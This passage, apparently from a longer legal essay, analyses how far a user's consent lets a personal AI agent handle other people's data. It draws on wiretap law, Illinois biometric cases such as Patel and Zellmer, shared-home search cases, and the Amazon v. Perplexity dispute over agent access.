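The tests give different results only for companies that could use the conversation but don't. Otter's alleged training puts it in the last row, so Judge Lee could distinguish *Noom* without rejecting that case's test.

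In August 2025, Judge Susan Illston ruled on a company whose position was less clear, in a case about an AI system that takes pizza orders by telephone. She adopted the capability test and let the claims proceed, as Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025) reports. The wording of section 631 provides a good argument for this test, because it separately prohibits reading a communication without everyone's consent and using what one has learned from it. If a company were liable for reading only when it also used the information, the first prohibition would add nothing to the second. The test also suits the speakers, who can't see what a company later does with their words.

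The extension test also has merit. Almost any company that processes speech on its own servers could in principle use that speech for other purposes, and a test that makes all of them eavesdroppers would cover a deaf person's captioning service along with Otter. A company could avoid the problem by having its software transcribe on the user's own computer and send nothing back. The software would then be a tool under both tests.

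Courts have not settled on either. Holland & Knight (2026) finds no bright-line rule and decisions in favour of both sides. In November 2025 a federal court in San Diego refused to dismiss a claim under California's privacy act against Invoca, another AI vendor. *Google Avoids Wiretap Claims Over AI Customer Service Calls* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed claims that Google had trained its AI on customers' calls to Home Depot. The judge sent people who had called Verizon, Uber and Discover to arbitration. Google had argued that the callers agreed to recording through the businesses' own terms and that this agreement covered Google. That argument depends on the callers' own consent, so it would not help Otter with someone like Brewer, who had agreed to no terms.

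A similar issue arises in *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, which concerns an agent that answers the phone for Chipotle restaurants. Bleicher and Landis report that the plaintiff heard a notice that the call "will be recorded". She argues that the notice did not mention that a second company would keep her words to improve its models. If she is right, even someone asked for her own consent may have agreed only to the restaurant's recording.

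If a court decides that a notetaker is merely the user's tool, the company has a good defence under section 631, but the user may be worse off. Section 632 prohibits her from recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent, and if the notetaker is her tool, she made the recording. If the notetaker is a separate listener, she may still be liable, because section 631 also covers anyone who "aids, agrees with, employs, or conspires with" the eavesdropper. The other participants' consent is missing in both cases, and the court's decision mainly affects whether the company, the user or both are liable.

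### The cousin's illness

The family messages that Ana's agent sends to the caterer raise a different problem, since nobody records or intercepts anything. Suppose a cousin has written to Ana that she is having chemotherapy, can't eat raw fish or soft cheese for now, and hasn't told the rest of the family. The agent finds the message while looking for dietary requirements and forwards it to the caterer.

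This is probably lawful under the American statutes. The cousin sent the message to Ana, who may read it and may let software read it for her. If the agent gets the message from Ana's email provider, section 2702(b)(3) lets the provider release it with Ana's consent alone. California law doesn't help the cousin either, because the message was no longer in transit.

But these statutes deal with how someone obtains a message. The cousin gave Ana permission to receive the message, but not to pass it on. The argument about the listener's risk explains only why the cousin can't bring a wiretap claim if Ana is indiscreet. A friend who shares a confidence still betrays it, even if the person who confided in her took that risk.

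The law in some countries supports this view. English courts recognise a duty of confidence, set out in *Coco v A.N. Clark* (1969), a dispute over a moped engine design. A recipient breaches the duty if she uses information without authority, the information is confidential in nature, and she obtained it in circumstances that imposed an obligation of confidence. The duty can also apply between friends. In *McKennitt v Ash* (2006), the Court of Appeal upheld an order against parts of a book about the singer Loreena McKennitt by a former friend. The friend had argued that the experiences she described were also her own, much as Ana objects that the messages are part of her life too. The court did not think that sharing those experiences entitled the friend to publish McKennitt's private information.

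American law gives the cousin less protection. Courts there impose duties of confidence mainly on professionals such as doctors and lawyers. The tort of publicising private facts generally requires disclosure to the public or to a large number of people, so telling one caterer would generally not be enough. In much of the United States, then, Ana's agent could wrong the cousin and she would have no good claim in court.

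If the cousin mentioned the food so that whoever is cooking would know, she authorised Ana to pass on what she can't eat, but hardly the reason, and certainly not the sentence about the rest of the family. The caterer only needs a note saying that one guest can't have raw fish or soft cheese. He doesn't need the message, the diagnosis or, if he is serving a buffet with labels, even her name. A tactful niece would write that note. An agent that treats access to Ana's inbox as permission to forward its contents would send the whole message, even if Ana had given it the same permission as an agent that sent only the note.

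## Photographs that show other people

Ana's cousin chose what to write to her, but people in photographs have often chosen much less. Some posed, others were just in the background, and a few never noticed the camera. What Ana needs from them depends on whether she just takes and keeps the picture, publishes it, or lets software measure the faces in it to produce face templates, data that let a computer recognise the same people in other pictures.

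Permission for one of these acts doesn't carry over to the others. An aunt who smiles at Ana's camera has tacitly agreed to the picture, and probably to Ana keeping it, but she may still mind finding it on Facebook. Her smile can hardly count as agreement to a face template, because nothing at a birthday party suggests that anyone will make one.

The law makes similar distinctions. The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Patel v. Facebook, Inc.* (2019) quotes the American Law Institute's 1977 list of four privacy torts. One is intruding on someone's seclusion, which would cover a photographer who hides in a hotel bathroom. The others mostly concern what somebody does with a picture afterwards: appropriating a person's name or likeness, giving unreasonable publicity to their private life, and publicly presenting them in a false light. In Europe, a recognisable photograph is personal data under the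 GDPR. Under Recital 51, it becomes biometric data only when it is processed by technical means that allow unique identification. Using biometric data to identify people needs a further justification, as using health data does.

### The written release in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) expressly excludes photographs but covers retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of "hand or face geometry". The legislators explained that people can change a compromised social security number but not their biological features.

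Before a company collects such data, it must tell the person in writing that it is doing so, why, and for how long. It must also receive a written release from the subject "or the subject's legally authorized representative". A small child's parent might qualify, but a friend who has the picture on her phone does not. The statute therefore leads to the same conclusion as the argument about the chain of authority.

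A European company without someone's consent can look for another legal basis, such as legitimate interests, but the Illinois act has no equivalent of that basis. It exempts some organisations, including many financial institutions and government contractors. For everyone else, collecting a person's template without a release is unlawful, so her consent usually determines whether the collection was lawful. Even with her consent, nobody who holds the data may sell them or otherwise profit from them.

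Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent or $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly, or for her actual loss if that is greater. Under a 2024 amendment, a company that repeatedly collects the same data from the same person by the same method owes her only one such payment.

### Patel and the friends who supplied the names

Facebook has long let users "tag" friends in photographs, which labels a face with a name and links it to the friend's profile. In 2010 it launched Tag Suggestions, which scanned uploaded photographs for faces, turned each face into data called a face signature, and compared the signature with stored templates. If it found a match, it suggested a name to the person who uploaded the photograph.

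Facebook first had to match faces to names. It said it made a face template only for users who had been tagged in at least one photograph and had not opted out. A user's friends could therefore supply the name Facebook needed to make her template. Facebook notified her of the tag and let her remove it, but knowing that a friend had tagged her would not tell her that Facebook would measure her face.

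Nimesh Patel and two other Illinois users sued Facebook for making templates of their faces without a written release. Facebook replied that they had not suffered the concrete harm that a federal court requires. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in August 2019. It reasoned that Facebook could use a template to find someone in any of the hundreds of millions of photographs that people upload each day, and work out where she had been and with whom. It added that a template might be used to identify her in a surveillance photo from the street or to unlock her phone. The court therefore concluded that making one without consent was an invasion of her private affairs, like those covered by the older privacy torts.

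The court didn't discuss whether the act's exclusion of photographs protects software that works from them, but it called Facebook's alleged collection and storage of templates "the very substantive harm targeted by" the act. It let the case continue as a class action without deciding whether Facebook had broken the law.

Facebook then settled. Judge James Donato rejected the first proposal, partly because it didn't appear to require Facebook to change much, and Facebook added $100 million. He approved a $650 million settlement in *In re Facebook Biometric Information Privacy Litigation* (N.D. Cal. 2021), with at least $345 for each class member who filed a claim. About 22% of the class filed claims, a high rate for a consumer case.

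Facebook also agreed to turn face recognition off for every user who had not opted in, and its product manager testified that it would do this worldwide. It had to delete each class member's face template unless that person expressly consented after a separate explanation. Unlike the Gmail settlement, this one required Facebook to ask the people whose faces it had measured. However, the class included only Facebook users in Illinois for whom Facebook had stored a template, so people without accounts got nothing.

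### Zellmer, who had no account

Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but his friends uploaded photographs of him, and Tag Suggestions scanned his face. He sued Facebook under the same act. In 2022 Judge Donato rejected his main claim because he thought it "patently unreasonable" to make Facebook seek consent from total strangers. Facebook could have complied only by abandoning the feature. Twoo had made much the same objection about the people in its members' address books.

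In *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), the Ninth Circuit rejected that reasoning. Because the act protects "a person's or a customer's" data, the court concluded that it must also protect people who are not customers. Illinois courts apply a statute's clear wording even when the consequences are harsh, so the only relevant question was whether Meta, formerly Facebook, had collected Zellmer's biometric data without his consent. The court did not consider whether the friends who had uploaded the pictures had consented to the scan.

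Zellmer lost anyway, because the court held that the data could not identify him. It decided that a "biometric identifier" must be able to identify a person, partly because of the ordinary meaning of "identifier" and partly because everything on the statute's list is unique to one individual.

Facebook's Tag Suggestions software found a face in a photograph, cropped the picture around it, and centred and scaled the crop. It then turned the crop into a string of numbers, called a face signature, and compared this with the templates of users who were connected to the uploader and had face recognition switched on. It deleted the signature whether or not it found a match, so each signature existed for a tiny fraction of a second. Facebook made templates only for its users, so it had none of Zellmer, who was not a user. A Meta product manager declared that nobody could reconstruct a face from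 the numbers.

Zellmer pointed out that a signature could predict a person's age and gender, and that it included the coordinates of his face in the picture. The court replied that such facts don't identify anyone. The predictions were also unreliable, since the software had wrongly matched Zellmer to a woman.

The court's statement that face signatures "cannot identify" is plausible for Zellmer, because Facebook had no template with his name on it, but it is odd as a general claim. When a picture showed a Facebook user, the software used her signature to find her name. If Facebook had kept a named template for Zellmer, a new signature of the same kind could have identified him.

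The ruling therefore gives little protection to software that builds a labelled collection of faces. The Ninth Circuit distinguished its case from *Hazlitt v. Apple* (2020), which concerned the Photos app on Apple's devices. The plaintiffs in *Hazlitt* alleged that the app analysed saved pictures to identify the device's user, and that people could attach names to the faces in its "People" album. A federal court in Illinois let the claim proceed, holding that the act covers face scans that could identify somebody, even if the company doesn't use them to do so. An appeals court later vacated the judgment on other grounds.

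Practical difficulties also influenced the Ninth Circuit more than its criticism of Judge Donato suggests. When it defined "identifier", the court noted that its reading would save Meta from either abandoning key services or risking perpetual liability. It had just rejected a similar argument about which people the act protects, but here it used the argument to help decide which data the act covers.

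The court did not decide whether a company "collects" data that it deletes almost at once. Facebook's method resembles the "compare and forget" procedure that the Belgian regulator would have allowed for telephone numbers. Meta still does something similar under its AI Verification Terms, deleting the numerical representations of users' photographs within seconds of making them.

Other courts may not follow *Zellmer*. *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit* (2024), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the Ninth Circuit, which sits in the western United States, is not ordinarily the leading authority on an Illinois statute. If courts disagree about the ruling, the Illinois Supreme Court may have to clarify the law.

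### Pictures that nobody chose to upload

Tag Suggestions scanned pictures that users had chosen to post on Facebook, while a newer feature works with pictures still on their phones. The Hacker News (2025) reported that some users who tried to create a Facebook Story were asked to "allow cloud processing". If they agreed, Facebook would select pictures and videos from their camera rolls and upload them to its servers "on an ongoing basis" to suggest ideas for posts. According to a version of the notice quoted by Hyperallergic, Meta's AI could analyse "media and facial features" and would use information such as the "presence of people or objects".

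These words don't establish that Meta makes templates that can identify people, because software can analyse facial features just to find a picture in which everyone is smiling. But the user who taps "Allow" accepts the analysis of every face in her camera roll, including the faces of people who have avoided Facebook altogether.

In at least one version of Meta's AI terms, as quoted by the local radio station KPEL 96.5, users promised not to upload images that they knew included residents of Illinois or Texas "unless you are their legally authorized representative and consent on their behalf". The wording closely follows the Illinois act. Like Meta's device terms, the clause is based on the assumption that a user's own permission doesn't cover other people.

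Taken literally, the clause would also stop a user whose friend in Chicago has agreed, because the user still isn't the friend's representative. The clause is even harder to obey when Meta chooses the pictures. Malwarebytes' *Facebook wants to look at your entire camera roll* mentions it in discussing cloud processing. To comply there, a user would have to look through thousands of photographs for Texans before allowing the upload. The clause would not protect a friend who lives in Ohio.

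In April 2026 Meta began offering camera-roll suggestions in the EU and the UK. According to Meta's *Now Rolling Out* (2026), users must opt in, only they see the suggestions, and Meta doesn't use the pictures to target advertisements. It also doesn't use them to improve its AI unless the user publishes them or shares them with one of its AI features. These limits protect the other people in the pictures to some extent, because a private picture can embarrass fewer people. But the user makes every decision, including whether to share a picture and so let Meta use it to improve its AI, and the announcement doesn't mention the other people.

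European regulators have so far focused on whether the user herself agreed. In November 2026 Italy's data protection authority fined Meta €805 million over an earlier feature that suggested posts from the galleries of Android phones. IBTimes UK's *Meta's $887M Nightmare* reports that Facebook switched the feature on by default and asked for access through a single permission covering several functions. Once a user granted full permission, the app could read her whole gallery. The authority estimated that this might have affected 20 million people in Italy.

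Meta calls the feature simple, says it works only after users grant permission on their phones, and plans to appeal. The authority applied a rule that requires consent before an app accesses information on someone's phone. A clear, separate request to the phone's owner might therefore have satisfied the rule, even if nobody asked the relatives in her photos. But an app that uploads the photos also processes the relatives' personal data, which requires a legal basis under the GDPR. The Italian authority may address this question later, since Gândul's *Amendă record de 805 milioane de euro pentru Meta în Italia* reports that the authority has reserved the right to separately investigate the cloud processing launched in 2026.

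### The album for Ana's mother

Ana's agent can send sixty family photographs to a printer. The printer needs the pictures but not the names of the people in them, and can delete the files once the album has arrived. Relatives who pose at family parties expect somebody to make albums, and most would have no reason to object. The Illinois act wouldn't apply, because the printer receives only photographs.

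Some pictures might still cause trouble. Ana would leave out a picture of her cousin in a hospital bed, since the rest of the family doesn't know that the cousin is ill. The cousin would care much more about guests seeing it in the album than about the printer seeing it, so her complaint would be about publishing the picture, even though it would reach only one family. An agent that picked the sharpest sixty pictures might include it, which is a good reason for Ana to check the selection before it goes to the printer.

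Suppose the printer offers an album with a page for each of the forty guests, and the agent accepts. The printer's software scans every face, groups the pictures by person, and attaches names the agent supplies from Ana's address book. The printer then holds a labelled face template for each guest. It couldn't use Meta's defence against Zellmer, because these templates can identify the guests, which is why Ana wanted them. In Illinois, the printer would need a written release from every guest. Ana could sign for herself and perhaps for her own small children. If the printer negligently scanned all forty guests without releases, they could claim a total of $40,000.

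Ana might answer that she can recognise all forty guests at a glance, so they lose nothing if software does the same work faster. This is persuasive if the sorting happens on her own phone and the templates stay there. The Illinois act might still apply, because it covers individuals as well as companies and has no household exemption like the GDPR's. A court would have to decide whether Ana or the maker of the software had collected the data. Requiring forty signed releases to sort an album on one phone seems excessive.

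Ana's argument is much weaker when the printer holds the templates. She can't give anyone else her ability to recognise her aunt, but a company can copy a template, compare it with every other picture it receives, or lose it to a thief. If the agent sorted the photographs by date instead, or asked Ana to choose one of each guest, she could still have her album without the printer scanning anyone's face.

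## Shared homes, computers and accounts

When Ana's agent books rooms for the party, it uses a travel account that she shares with her husband and that contains his details as well as hers. American judges have dealt for decades with the similar question of whether one resident can let the police search a shared home. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to search a home. They don't need one if an occupant with authority over the home agrees. This exception comes closer than almost any other legal rule, apart from proxy consent, to letting one adult bind another, because prosecutors can use what the police find against an occupant whom nobody asked.

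### Four cases about who may let the police in

In November 1970, police in Pardeeville, Wisconsin, arrested a bank robbery suspect named Matlock in the front yard of the house where he lived. They didn't ask him whether they could search it. Gayle Graff, whose parents rented the house, let them in and told them that she and Matlock shared a bedroom upstairs. They found $4,995 in the bedroom closet. In *United States v. Matlock* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court held that when a person with "common authority" over a place consents to a search of it, the consent is valid against an absent person who shares that authority.

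Common authority comes from using property together, with each person generally having "joint access or control for most purposes", and not from owning it. A landlord therefore can't let the police search a house he has rented to somebody else, and a hotel's night clerk can't let them into a guest's room. The Court reasoned that anyone who shares a place this way has a right of his own to let others inspect it, and that the people he lives with take the risk that he will. It had already applied this idea to a duffel bag that a man named Frazier shared with his cousin. Frazier argued that his cousin had permission to use only one compartment, but the Court refused to go into such "metaphysical subtleties".

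In July 1985, Gail Fischer told Chicago police that her boyfriend, Edward Rodriguez, had beaten her and was asleep in "our" apartment. She unlocked the door with her key, and the officers found cocaine inside. But Fischer had moved out almost a month earlier, paid no rent and never went there when Rodriguez was out. In *Illinois v. Rodriguez* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that she had no common authority over the apartment. The majority held that the entry would still be lawful if the officers had reasonably believed that she did, and sent the case back to the Illinois court to decide whether their belief was reasonable.

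Scott Randolph, unlike Matlock and Rodriguez, was able to object. In July 2001 his estranged wife, Janet, told police in Americus, Georgia, that he used cocaine and that their house contained evidence of it. A sergeant asked Randolph for permission to search, and he refused. The sergeant then asked Janet, who agreed and led him to a bedroom, where he found a drinking straw with powder on it. In *Georgia v. Randolph* (2006), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–3 that the police can't rely on one occupant's consent against another who is present and refuses. Justice Souter argued that no sensible visitor would enter a home on one occupant's invitation while another stood at the door saying "stay out". Chief Justice Roberts, dissenting, thought that a guest who had come to celebrate an occupant's birthday might well go in. He also objected that the rule protected an occupant at the front door but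 not one napping in the next room.

In *Fernandez v. California* (2014), the police had taken away the occupant who objected before the other occupant consented. Los Angeles police were looking for a robbery suspect when they heard screams from an apartment. Roxanne Rojas opened the door with fresh injuries, and Walter Fernandez appeared behind her and told the officers they had no right to come in. They arrested him on suspicion of assaulting her and took him away. About an hour later the police returned, and Rojas consented to a search. The Supreme Court upheld the search by six votes to three, because Randolph's case protected only an objector who was physically present and the police had good grounds for removing Fernandez. Justice Alito also thought that denying Rojas the right to let the police into her own home would be disrespectful to her. Justice Ginsburg dissented, saying that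 the police had had plenty of time to get a warrant.

### The co-occupant's own right

Rojas's permission could still count after Fernandez refused only because it was her own permission, about her own home. Someone who represents another person can't go on consenting in his name after he has refused, and Fernandez had clearly refused. His arrest didn't change his mind. It therefore makes little sense to say that Rojas consented for Fernandez, or Graff for Matlock. The cases would have to be described that way to be counterexamples to the chain of authority, the argument that Ana's agent can waive another person's claim only if Ana could.

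Roberts made a similar point in *Randolph*. He thought the facts of earlier cases refuted an older theory that the co-occupant acted as the absent person's agent. Matlock was in a squad car nearby and Rodriguez was in bed, so the police could have asked either of them. If a co-occupant could consent only on behalf of someone who was unavailable, the searches should have failed. Her authority came from her access to the place, not from any choice delegated to her.

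If Randolph's wife could admit the police in her own right, it seems strange that his objection could take that right away. Souter answered that her authority came from social custom among people who live together, not from property rights. By custom, any of them may admit a visitor while the others are out, even one the others dislike. But no custom lets one of them overrule another who is present, whether they disagree about guests or decoration.

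Deciding to share a home doesn't show that an absent occupant consented in advance to a search. A defender of the counterexample could find some support for advance consent in the Court's talk of assuming a risk, but accepting a risk differs from agreeing to the result. Someone who lends his car to a careless friend accepts the risk of a dent, and may have no one else to blame for it, but he hasn't agreed to have his car dented. Matlock took a chance on Graff's discretion, much as Ana's uncle does when he talks to her on the telephone. That may explain why Matlock had no constitutional complaint about the search, but it doesn't show that he agreed to it.

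### When the recipient makes an honest mistake

Rodriguez had argued that if a reasonable belief were enough, other people could "vicariously" waive his constitutional rights. Justice Scalia answered for the majority in *Rodriguez* that the Fourth Amendment protected him from unreasonable searches of his home, not from every search without his consent. Officers can act reasonably on a mistaken belief, as they do when they arrest the wrong man by an understandable error.

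Justice Marshall argued in dissent that a co-occupant's consent can defeat a person's privacy claim because someone who shares his home gives up part of his privacy. Rodriguez had given up none to Fischer, so in Marshall's view the search invaded his privacy even if the officers' mistake was understandable. The majority and the dissent disagreed about whether the officers needed valid consent, but neither thought that Rodriguez had consented or that Fischer had done so on his behalf.

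The caterer who receives the cousin's message from Ana's agent might be in the officers' position. If he reasonably assumes that Ana got the cousin's permission, it would be harsh to blame him for reading it, but his assumption doesn't give him her consent. The excuse also depends on what he could see. Scalia wrote that even when someone says outright that she lives in the home, an officer must inquire further if the circumstances would make a reasonable person doubt her claim of authority. A company that receives 400 contacts from a personal agent could hardly believe that all 400 people had agreed.

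The GDPR is stricter with companies than the Fourth Amendment is with police. A controller that relies on consent must be able to demonstrate that the data subject consented, so an invitation service can't defend itself by showing that it reasonably believed the person had consented. Without proof of consent, it would need another legal basis for processing the person's data.

Lawyers often describe the rule in *Rodriguez* as one of apparent authority. The term is narrower in agency law, where an outsider's belief that the agent has authority must come from something the represented person said or did. Apparent authority can make someone owe money under a contract he never wanted, which is fair only if he helped to create the impression and could have prevented it. If a shopkeeper leaves a friend in charge of the till, he should honour the sales she makes. But if a stranger telephones a supplier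 and claims to be the shop's buyer, the shopkeeper owes nothing, however convincing the call was, because he did nothing to create that impression.

How Fischer got her key would matter a great deal in agency law, but it mattered much less to whether the officers' belief was reasonable. She testified at a preliminary hearing that Rodriguez had given it to her, but said at trial that she had taken it without his knowledge. In agency law, other people may draw conclusions from a person's decision to hand over a key, whereas a key Fischer had taken would show nothing about what Rodriguez wanted. The officers could see only that she had a key and that it worked.

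A login is like Fischer's key in this respect. If Ana's agent opens the travel account and ticks a box confirming that all travellers accept the hotel's privacy terms, the hotel has confirmation only from Ana's software. If the hotel knew that her husband had given her the password, it could infer that he lets her use the account. Inferring that he also lets her agree to things in his name would be a large further step.

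### A shared computer with separate passwords

Computers have many more compartments than houses. Notra Trulock, a former head of intelligence at the US Department of Energy, shared a house with Linda Conrad, and both used a computer in her bedroom. Each had password-protected files, and neither knew the other's password. In 2000, FBI agents looking for classified information searched the computer with Conrad's permission and went through Trulock's files as well. Trulock and Conrad sued.

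In *Trulock v. Freeh* (2001), the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit held that, if these facts were true, Conrad could consent to a general search of the computer but not to a search of Trulock's protected files. Sharing the machine didn't give her access to everything on it. The court compared the files to a locked footlocker in a room that someone else may enter. By keeping his password from Conrad, Trulock had shown that he meant to exclude her, so he hadn't assumed the risk that she would let others look. He still couldn't recover damages from the agents for the search, because the law hadn't been clear enough at the time for them to know that they were breaking it. As in *Rodriguez*, the people who searched were excused even though the person whose things they saw hadn't consented.

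Trulock's password protected his privacy when the separate compartment in Frazier's duffel bag did not protect Frazier's, presumably because the password actually kept the other person out. Without it, Trulock would have been closer to the man in Roberts's *Randolph* dissent who saves pirated software on a drive his roommate can open. Roberts thinks the man has given up his privacy with respect to his roommate, whatever he hoped the roommate would do.

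Applied to the accounts that a personal agent can open, this reasoning gives different answers for different kinds of sharing:

- In a shared photo album, every member can see every picture, and anyone who adds one knows that another member may show it to a friend. Ana's agent can look through the album for her.
- A family plan for online storage often gives each member a separate space. Ana may pay for all of them, but that makes her more like a landlord than a co-occupant, and paying the bill doesn't let her agent read what her husband keeps in his.
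- Holders of a joint bank account can normally each see every payment, so Ana may look at her husband's. The people they have paid share no access to the account, and European law has a separate rule for them.

These answers cover looking at the material and perhaps showing it to somebody, but not everything software can do with it. A relative who adds a picture to an album accepts that the family may pass it round, but probably not that a printer's software will make templates of the faces.

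Agents also make passwords less reliable as a barrier. A browser on a family computer may have stored both spouses' passwords, so an agent using it could open the husband's mailbox as easily as Ana's. Conrad couldn't have opened Trulock's files. Ana's agent could open her husband's without being told the password, but it would have no more authority to do so than Conrad had. The separate password still shows what he meant to keep to himself. Couples who have told each other their passwords are a harder case. If he told Ana his so that she could find the insurance papers in an emergency, that permission seems too narrow to count as access for most purposes, although an officer or a judge might find it hard to tell how narrow it was.

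The search cases have only limited force here, because the Fourth Amendment restricts the government and doesn't regulate what spouses do with each other's email. Souter's appeal to custom carries over best, since he asked what people who share something may do when it affects one another. Two of the Court's practical arguments carry over badly. In *Randolph*, it decided that police needn't look for an occupant who might object, partly because this would take too much time. In *Fernandez*, it worried about how long an objection would last and which officers would have to know about it. But Ana's agent can message her husband in a second and wait until the evening for his answer, and an account can store his refusal until he withdraws it. An agent therefore has less excuse than a police officer for relying on the consent of whoever is present.

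The agent would only need to ask him before doing something the couple haven't done with the shared account, such as connecting it to a new company. Asking him about every booking would invite the careless approvals that Meta's executives feared.

### When the company that runs the account refuses

An online account also has a host, the company that runs it on its own computers, and the host may refuse to let an agent in even if Ana and her husband agree. In the leading American case, Power Ventures ran a website that let people see their accounts on several social networks in one place. Facebook users gave it access to their accounts, and in December 2008 it began a promotion that sent invitations to their friends through Facebook. Facebook told Power to stop and blocked its internet address, but Power switched to other addresses and continued.

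In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that Power had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against hacking. The users' permission might have been enough at first, but not after Facebook expressly refused Power access. The court imagined a man whose friend lends him the key to a safe deposit box. He needs his friend's permission to open the box and the bank's permission to be in the building. If he arrives with a shotgun, the bank can throw him out and keep him out.

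Amazon made a similar claim about an AI agent. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet, which runs on the user's own computer and has an optional Assistant that can shop for the user. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's requests in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon tried other technical blocks, sent a letter demanding that Perplexity stop, and sued in November 2025.

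On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending trial. She found that Amazon was likely to win because Perplexity had entered password-protected accounts without Amazon's authorisation (Ballard Spahr, 2026). As in *Power Ventures*, the customers' permission didn't replace the host's. She also ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data it had obtained this way (eWeek, *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*). McCarthy (2026), in *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service*, called the decision "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to AI agents. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit suspended it on 16 March, the day before it was due to begin (Digital Commerce 360, 2026).

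Perplexity argued that it had never entered Amazon's computers. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the browser on the customer's computer fetches a page from Amazon, and the Assistant sends a screenshot of it to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions, which the browser carries out. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. Perplexity also argued that any intention to open a protected page, such as the checkout, belonged to the customer who had told the Assistant to buy something. Amazon replied that servers that direct every step are not passive.

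At the appeal hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested an analogy closer to the bank one. According to a report carried by Stockopedia, he said the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers itself. He added that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy.

The Ninth Circuit accepted Perplexity's defence on 4 August 2026 and vacated the injunction. It held that the customer is the one who accesses Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help. The Assistant can't itself violate the CFAA, because the statute applies to persons and the court considered the Assistant a tool, "however advanced". The judges added that because the CFAA is also a criminal law, courts should resolve doubts about its meaning in the defendant's favour. They feared that Amazon's reading might make it a crime for ordinary customers to help Perplexity gain access. Amazon's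 claim under California's computer crime statute failed for the same reasons.

The ruling doesn't establish that a customer's permission overrides a host's refusal. ZwillGen point out that the court never decided whether Perplexity had acted without authorisation, because it found that Perplexity hadn't accessed anything. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision but notes that it distinguished *Power Ventures* without overruling it. Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case can continue in the district court, where Amazon may still rely on other laws.

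The Ninth Circuit said in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service for users. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* notes that Amazon's conditions on agents are addressed to users who "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent", not to companies like Perplexity. The ruling therefore protects the provider partly by treating the agent's acts as the user's own. A customer who lets an agent shop for her against Amazon's terms may be breaking her contract, even if nobody has hacked anything.

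The decision may not help agents that work differently. Muse runs in Meta's cloud, so its requests to a shop's website come from Meta's machine rather than the user's. That looks more like *Power Ventures*, and Wilson Sonsini advise providers to avoid such direct connections. It seems odd that Ana's permission should count for more with one agent than with another because of where the browser runs, which she may not know. The distinction is easier to defend in a statute about entering computers than as a general account of whose permission matters. In comments on McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, expects courts to examine closely what each provider does for its users. He warns that a provider may cross an "undefined and currently invisible line" beyond which the law treats it as the one acting.

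The host's permission has little to do with the other people whose information is in the account. Amazon objected to the Assistant for its own reasons, including security, and Perplexity says that Amazon also wants human customers who see its advertisements. Even if Amazon had allowed the Assistant, a screenshot of a customer's order history might have shown Perplexity what her husband had bought, or the address of a friend she had sent a present to. The Ninth Circuit held that receiving screenshots didn't by itself mean that Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers, but Perplexity still received whatever the screenshots showed. Amazon could not have consented to this for the husband, just as a hotel clerk cannot consent to the search of a guest's room.

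### Ana's travel account

Ana and her husband both use the travel account to book hotels, and neither asks the other first. This is the sort of custom that Souter described, so she can have her agent book rooms for the party in her own right, without his consent.

The account also contains his passport number and a record of his trips. Suppose one trip was for a job interview that he has mentioned only to Ana. He took the risk that she would see the trip when he used the shared account, and he told her about the interview anyway. The hotel needs the dates, the number of rooms and the guests' names, so the agent has no reason to send it details of his earlier trips, and it doesn't need to copy them into the provider's memory either. If he books his work travel through a separate profile with its own password, *Trulock* suggests that Ana's agent should not use that profile, even if the browser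 has saved the password.

He might also say, before the agent has done anything, that he doesn't want an AI company in their account. Ana can still use the account and book the rooms herself. But connecting the agent brings in an outsider, and people who share something have no general authority to admit outsiders when one of them refuses. Ana might answer that the agent is only her tool, as the Ninth Circuit held about Comet, so she isn't admitting anyone. That would be a good answer if the software ran entirely on her laptop. If it sends pictures of the account to a company's servers, her husband has reason to say that somebody else is looking. He isn't withdrawing consent, since he never gave it, but his refusal is a strong reason to keep the agent out, especially when Ana could book the few rooms by hand in ten minutes.

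## Payment records: the European rule for people on the other side of a transaction

Ana and her husband can both see every payment in their joint bank account. The people they pay or receive money from can't see the account, but it records their names, account numbers and whatever someone typed in the description field. Bank customers in the EU have a legal right to let outside companies read these records, so European regulators had to decide what those companies may do with information about people who aren't their customers.

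### How a service reads a bank account

The right comes from the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), which member states had to put into national law by January 2018. It created two kinds of service. An account information service gathers a customer's balances and transactions from one or more banks and shows them in one place. A payment initiation service orders payments from her account at her request. The EDPB's *Guidelines 06/2020 on the interplay of the Second Payment Services Directive* (2020) describes an imaginary app called HappyPayments that offers both.

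Suppose Ana wants to know where her money goes. She signs a contract with HappyPayments, which needs a licence to offer this service, and chooses the accounts it may read. The contract must make clear what HappyPayments will do with her data. HappyPayments then asks her bank for the data, which the bank must supply even if the two companies have no contract, and sorts her spending into categories such as energy and leisure. HappyPayments may not use, access or store the data for anything except the service she asked for, and PSD2 gives it no right to read her savings or mortgage accounts.

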